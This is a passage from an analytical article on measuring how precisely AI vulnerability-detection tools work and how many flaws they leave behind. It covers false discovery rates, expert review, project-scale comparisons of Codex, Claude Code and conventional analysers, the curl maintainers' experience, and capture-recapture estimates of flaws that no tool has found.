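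The study does not measure false alarms. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not score findings that matched no recorded flaw, because their records cover only flaws that somebody has already reported. An agent could therefore improve its discovery rate by reporting more findings. In the repository states where Sonnet missed the known flaw, it still returned five findings on average. In one such state, the known flaw exposed private messages through one of a service's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. Sonnet returned eight findings about missing permission checks on five related endpoints. The researchers write that all eight could be genuine, and they later describe Sonnet's extra findings as real vulnerabilities, but they do not report checking them.

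### Findings that match no known flaw

Sonnet's eight findings could be false alarms or new discoveries, and comparing them with the list of known flaws can't show which they are. Counting every unlisted finding as false gives an upper limit on the false discovery rate, but the true rate may be far lower.

Liu and Böhme took Creed's first finding for each of the 50 vulnerable functions in their test, and 23 of these matched the known flaw. When they read the other 27, they judged 14 to be real flaws missing from the ground truth and 13 to be false. The false discovery rate was therefore 26%. It would have been 54% if they had counted every unmatched finding as false. Developers had already patched 11 of the 14, which is good evidence that those were real. In 10 of the 13 false findings, Creed had described a risk correctly, but code elsewhere in the program prevented it.

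The 26% probably doesn't hold for the rest of Creed's output. The 260 findings after the first ones added only 16 known flaws, and nobody has reviewed the remainder.

Liu and Böhme also propose a measure that avoids the question, called overhead, which is the number of findings a detector returns for each known flaw it finds. Creed returned 310 findings and found 39 known flaws, an overhead of 7.9. VulTrial, in which several LLM agents debate each finding, had a lower overhead of 3.3 but found only 21 of the 50 flaws. Like precision, overhead depends on how common flaws are, and every function in this test had one. If only 3% of functions were vulnerable and Creed returned as many findings per safe function as per vulnerable one, somebody would have to read about 265 findings for each known flaw it found.

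Conde and colleagues treat the list of known flaws as unfinished. Experts periodically review findings that match nothing on the list and add the real ones, and earlier results are then rescored automatically. One of their three test applications came from a benchmark that, like Cybench, counts recovering a hidden string as success, yet their list for that application has 20 flaws. Deliberately vulnerable applications such as those in RealVuln may likewise contain more flaws than their makers know of. The drawback is that additions to the list depend on what the tested agents report, so a new agent that finds different flaws looks worse than it is until experts have reviewed its findings.

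Expert review of a random sample is usually the most practical way to estimate a false discovery rate. A sample of 100 findings gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points, even if the detector returned 50,000. The estimate depends on the reviewers' skill and on how much of the surrounding program they read. Running an attack can also confirm a finding, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the finding is false.

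### Eleven tools on live projects

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 tools on the current code of 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. Five were purpose-built LLM-based detectors, two were the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and four were conventional analysers. The researchers took up to 300 warnings per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and had Codex label each one true or false. People checked a sample of 621 labels and agreed with 94% of them.

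| Tool | False discovery rate, C and C++ | False discovery rate, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 9.1% (2 of 22) | 31.8% (7 of 22) |
| Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% (40 of 54) | 81.8% (63 of 77) |
| CodeQL | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 92.7% |
| LLM-based detectors, with GPT-5.4 | 95.4–95.6% | 78.7–100% |

The counts follow from the published averages.

Codex did far better than everything else, but its 9.1% comes from only 22 warnings and is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 28%. Codex also labelled its own warnings. The reviewers checked up to five true and five false labels per tool and repository, so they must have seen most of Codex's 44 warnings, but the paper reports no separate agreement rate for them.

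A tool can get a low false discovery rate by reporting very little, and Codex averaged fewer than two warnings per project. Nobody knows how many flaws it missed in those projects. Li and colleagues also tested the tools on 265 known flaws in older code, where Codex found 62% and Claude Code 72%, so Codex can find many flaws despite its caution.

When testing on known flaws, the researchers counted unmatched warnings in the vulnerable files as false, arguing that the tools' false alarm rates were so high that few of these warnings could be real. By this rule, Codex had a false discovery rate of about 60% on C and C++, compared with 9% on the live projects. Claude Code's rates were 73% and 74%, respectively. The rule may have counted some of Codex's real discoveries as false alarms, but the code also differed between the two tests, so the comparison can't show how many.

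Most false alarms (63%) arose because a tool treated harmless code as relevant to a flaw, and another 15% because a tool did not follow the program from one function to the next. In one such case, Claude Code reported a memory leak in a function that could exit without releasing memory, although the function's caller released it.

### What reviewers and maintainers confirm

Deployed tools now produce enough findings to measure their precision outside the laboratory, and the published figures range from about 11% to 94%.

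The high figure comes from Anthropic, which publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities before any triage (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside security firms working with the company had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

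The 94.2% applies only to the one-sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. If all the unreviewed candidates were false, the overall share of real flaws would be 16%, and if they were all real, it would be 99%. At least at first, the reviewed findings were not a random sample. The 1,752 that the company and six firms had assessed by May were all rated high or critical, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. The evidence is probably stronger for the findings a model rates as most serious, so the rest may well contain more false alarms. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen candidates from the remaining 31,590 would give the share of real flaws in that group to within about seven percentage points.

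Maintainers, who know the code best, have judged only a fraction of the findings. VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% had reached a project's maintainer after five months. Anthropic has since sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, warning that some may be false positives. If Anthropic publishes the maintainers' decisions, the results should be less affected by selection than the 94.2% figure.

The low figure comes from curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports on 45 findings the project received from an AI scanner. Stenberg, who leads curl's development, and the other maintainers reached an initial verdict on all 45, not just the most promising ones. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities (11.1%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a recommended change that would have introduced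 the vulnerability it described.

This scanner's false discovery rate depends on what counts as a true positive. Of 45 findings, 40 (89%) were wrong if only vulnerabilities count, but only four (9%) were wrong if any real bug counts. A company using the broader definition and a maintainer using the narrower one could therefore publish very different figures for the same findings.

Other batches of reports to curl had similar results. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, sent 22 issues after a week of study. The maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026. Nearly all security reports to curl now show signs of AI assistance, and about 15–16% of all reports are confirmed as vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. Reports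 can be careful even when few are confirmed. Stenberg called their quality "way higher than ever before" in a May post quoted by Willison (2026).

Selection probably explains part of the gap between 11% and 94%, and the stricter definition may explain another part. The code also matters, because people have searched curl for flaws for decades and fewer are left than in most projects. With a lower base rate of flaws, even a good detector will have lower precision there.

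### What low overlap between tools suggests

If two tools search the same code and report mostly different real flaws, many more probably remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one tool finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 10 in common. The second tool found a quarter of the first tool's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, the code contains about 120. Together the tools have found 60, so about 60 are undiscovered.

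The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two tools find flaws independently. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. Two LLMs will tend to find the same easy flaws, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. They can also miss the same flaws. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri identified four kinds of flaw that all three of their models consistently missed, including mistakes in business rules and data that passes through several services before doing harm. Comparing those models with one another would never reveal such flaws.

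False alarms have the opposite effect, since two tools seldom make the same mistake. This is the main problem with a study by the security company Echo, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on three unnamed open-source projects, then reduced 446 raw findings to 121 distinct "potential issues". Of these, one came from all three models, 20 came from two models and 100 came from only one.

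For three tools, a standard estimate of the number of flaws that all of them missed is (2/3) × a² / (2b), where a is the number that exactly one tool found and b the number that exactly two found. Echo's figures give (2/3) × 100² / 40, or about 167. But if half of the 100 single-model findings are false, the estimate drops to about 42. Echo used automated exploits to test the 55 findings rated high or critical and confirmed 31 at high severity, so false findings could have passed its filtering. As a vendor, it also has an interest in showing that one model isn't enough.

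Chance differences between runs can also reduce overlap. Conde and colleagues ran each of their agents three times on the same applications. Pooling the three runs nearly doubled the recall of one agent, Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs of the same agent can therefore find quite different flaws, and some of the difference between Echo's models may be due to chance. Codex and Claude Code overlapped substantially on the known flaws in the study by Li and colleagues, where false alarms can't affect the comparison.

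The history of curl in 2026 is better evidence that a search can leave many flaws behind. In May, Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single CVE in the program. The security company AISLE reports that the next wave of research led to a release with 18 CVEs, six of which it had found. AISLE has a product to promote, but Stenberg also gave the figure of 18 in his letter of 12 June. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release was to fix another 22. Some of these flaws may be in recently written code, though AISLE describes one of its six as the oldest issue ever reported in curl.

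Recall on known flaws may also overstate how well an agent finds undiscovered ones. Earlier tools and people found the known flaws, so these are probably easier to find than the rest. An agent that finds 69% of them may find a much smaller share of the flaws that everyone else has missed.
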